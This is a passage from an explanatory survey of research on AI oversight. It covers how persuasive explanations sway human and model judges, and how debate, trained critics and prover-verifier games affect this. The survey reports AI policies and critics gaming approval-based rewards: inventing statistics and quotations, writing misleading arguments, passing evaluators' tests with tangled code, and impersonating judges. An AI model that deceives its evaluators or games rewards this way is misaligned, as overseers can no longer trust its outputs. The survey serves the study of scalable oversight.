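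The evaluators stayed careful, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. The trained reading policy wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and its invented statistics and selective quotations were harder to dismiss. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests.

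Only the reading task included written arguments; the programs came without them. The experiment shows that training on approval made the arguments more misleading. But every evaluator in the reading task saw an argument, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with the answers alone.

### Explanations or quoted evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had raters check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with either no help or one of nine forms of help from an AI assistant. About 72 people took part in each condition. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence in its own verdict. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of these sentences.

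Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant judged correctly. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy on those sentences to 86%, but made them significantly less accurate on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. The gain and the loss roughly canceled out. Raters were misled when a verdict appeared with reasoning or a confidence score, but neither reasoning alone nor a verdict alone misled them significantly.

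Search results with verbatim quotations worked better. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant was right, and did not lower it where the assistant was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). A debate between two versions of the assistant, each arguing for a different verdict, neither helped nor hurt raters.

In a later round, practice had made raters considerably more accurate without help, and quoted evidence no longer improved their results. Showing them the reasoning, verdicts and confidence together now lowered their overall accuracy.

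*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of explanations when all participants could also open the underlying evidence on the same screen. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims with AI verdicts, half of which were wrong, and chose whether to use each verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
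|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how people used the verdicts weren't statistically significant, but people given explanations opened clearly less of the evidence. This did them little harm here, where each claim had only two short documents. It could matter much more to someone checking a judge's verdict on a long report.

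An AI's persuasive reasons do damage where a person would otherwise have caught its mistake, so the damage is limited by how much people can add to the AI's judgment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgments was just 0.4 points more accurate than using the AI alone.

### Model judges become more lenient

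An explanation can sway a language model too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the accompanying text. The table averages the results over 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
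|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient. In terms of the two acceptance rates,

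d′ = z(a_right) − z(a_wrong)

c = −½ [z(a_right) + z(a_wrong)],

where z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more willingness to accept. In the example with 100 verdicts, persuasive reasons lower d′ from 1.05 to 0.65 and c from 0 to −0.71, so the reader becomes both less discerning and more lenient. For the 14 judges, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while d′ showed no clear change. The explanations mainly made them more lenient.

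Persuasive arguments written with 41 different techniques worked no better than plain justifications, and more rhetorical arguments had no larger effect. The effect came from support for the particular answer, since generic filler made the judges slightly stricter. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer 36–39% of the time, compared with 10% for filler.

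Persuasive explanations misled judges even on easy questions. The judges averaged 93.2% when they answered these questions themselves, but the explanations cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Pointing to evidence could mislead them more. On another set of questions, plain explanations lowered the rejection rate from 73.0% to 57.5%, and drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it to 50.3%. The box marked a real object even when the answer was wrong. Quoted evidence could mislead in the same way if an assistant picks a genuine passage that doesn't settle the question.

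The effect was much larger in open models than in proprietary ones. On the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna even rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect varied by model. It raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowered another's.

### Adding an opposing critic

A critic can give the reader reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to accept it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any models. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. In the debates, a critic first agreed or disagreed with the answer, and then both sides argued. The table gives errors as a share of all puzzles for two judges.

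| What the judge read | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong accepted | Gemini 3 Flash: right rejected | Opus 4.5: wrong accepted | Opus 4.5: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 13.3% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Answer and its author's defense | 18.3% | 0.8% | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Debate | 8.3% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The author's defense made wrong answers more convincing to both judges, but it reduced their total errors because they rejected fewer right answers. Adding a critique then kept the judges from accepting many of the wrong answers, without making them go back to rejecting right ones. One critique worked about as well as a full debate with later rebuttals.

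Debate improved judgments in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic wrote. To see whether judges were checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus sort their responses into four kinds of behavior:

- verification, where the judge traces the code or works out the rule itself
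- shortcuts, where it repeats or defers to someone's claim
- frame inheritance, where it checks the answer only against its author's own account of the problem
- rationalization, where it constructs an argument for the wrong verdict.

In the three pairs that benefited, the judges verified at least 91% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. In one of the other pairs, gpt-oss-20b verified 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it had another opinion to defer to. No human checked the sorting, but differences this large are unlikely to come from labeling errors alone.

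In one case, gpt-oss-20b, acting as the judge, gave convincing reasons for a wrong verdict. A program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a neat table of checks, which listed a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Someone who read only the table would have had little reason to doubt the verdict.

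Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections also had different causes. Judges accepted wrong answers because they checked too little, and 89–100% of wrong acceptances on the puzzles involved frame inheritance. They often rejected right answers after arguing at length for a mistake, and 67–100% of wrong rejections across all the tasks involved rationalization.

### Being right, convincing and winning

Training puts more pressure on a critic than a single debate does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a solver writes answers to hard math problems, a critic responds, and a weaker, fixed judge decides whether the solver is right. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained critics with three different rewards. The table shows these rewards in simplified form, assuming that all eight of the judge's votes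 agree.

| Outcome | Being right | Convincing the judge of the truth | Winning the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic shows that a wrong solution is wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic objects to a wrong solution, but the judge accepts it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic and judge both accept a right solution | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critic persuades the judge that a right solution is wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rewards need known answers, and Kenton and colleagues tested them with a fixed solver. The critic rewarded for being right learned to classify solutions well, while the one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The two rewards measure different tasks, so their sizes aren't comparable, but the results suggest a critic can recognize an error long before it can convince a judge of it. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its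 verdict. That resistance could protect it from false arguments but also make it ignore true ones.

The debate reward doesn't require known answers, but it rewards the critic for false objections that persuade the judge. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode them, and the critic went from often conceding that a solution was right to rarely doing so. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations from the solver.

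Despite this behavior, debate worked better than having the judge read solutions alone. The solver trained without a critic earned rising rewards while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With critiques limited to 50–150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from checking the answers directly. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but stability matters more when there are no known answers to show when to stop training.

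### Training the reader to resist

Prover-verifier games train both the model that writes solutions and the model that checks them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a helpful prover writes convincing correct solutions, a sneaky prover writes convincing solutions with subtle errors, and a verifier learns to tell them apart. The sneaky prover keeps producing arguments that fool the current verifier, and the verifier then trains on those arguments.

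Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Unlike the people, the verifier had learned from the misleading examples. This kind of game can therefore produce a verifier that is harder to mislead and, as a by-product, a prover that is better at misleading people.

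Asking one model to solve a problem and also make its solution easy to check can reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. A solver finds the answer, and an honest translator turns it into a proof that the verifier can check. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so that it can avoid it, and argues for a wrong one. According to a theorem in the paper, at the game's equilibrium the honest translator preserves the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts its proofs of correct answers and rejects proofs of wrong ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium. Both games also need known answers to train the verifier.

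### Known answers and honest persuasion

When the answers are known, rewarding correctness directly removes most of the incentive to persuade. Wen and colleagues did this with the same training method, and the policies became more accurate, while their wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the researchers' view that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the tasks where people most need an overseer usually have no known answers.

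Even without one, rewarding a model for being convincing can favor the truth. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), language models read arguments against their own answers. Fuller reasoning was more persuasive whether or not it was correct, but the models were always less likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Honest arguments therefore had an advantage, though not a decisive one.

Kenton and colleagues saw that advantage during training. They told the solver to give wrong answers but rewarded it only for convincing the judge. It soon began solving the problems correctly anyway, and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. At that stage, solving a problem correctly was probably the easiest way to convince the judge. Without a critic, accuracy later declined, as it had under normal instructions. Once the solver had learned most of what it could,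 making its remaining errors more convincing was presumably easier than correcting them.
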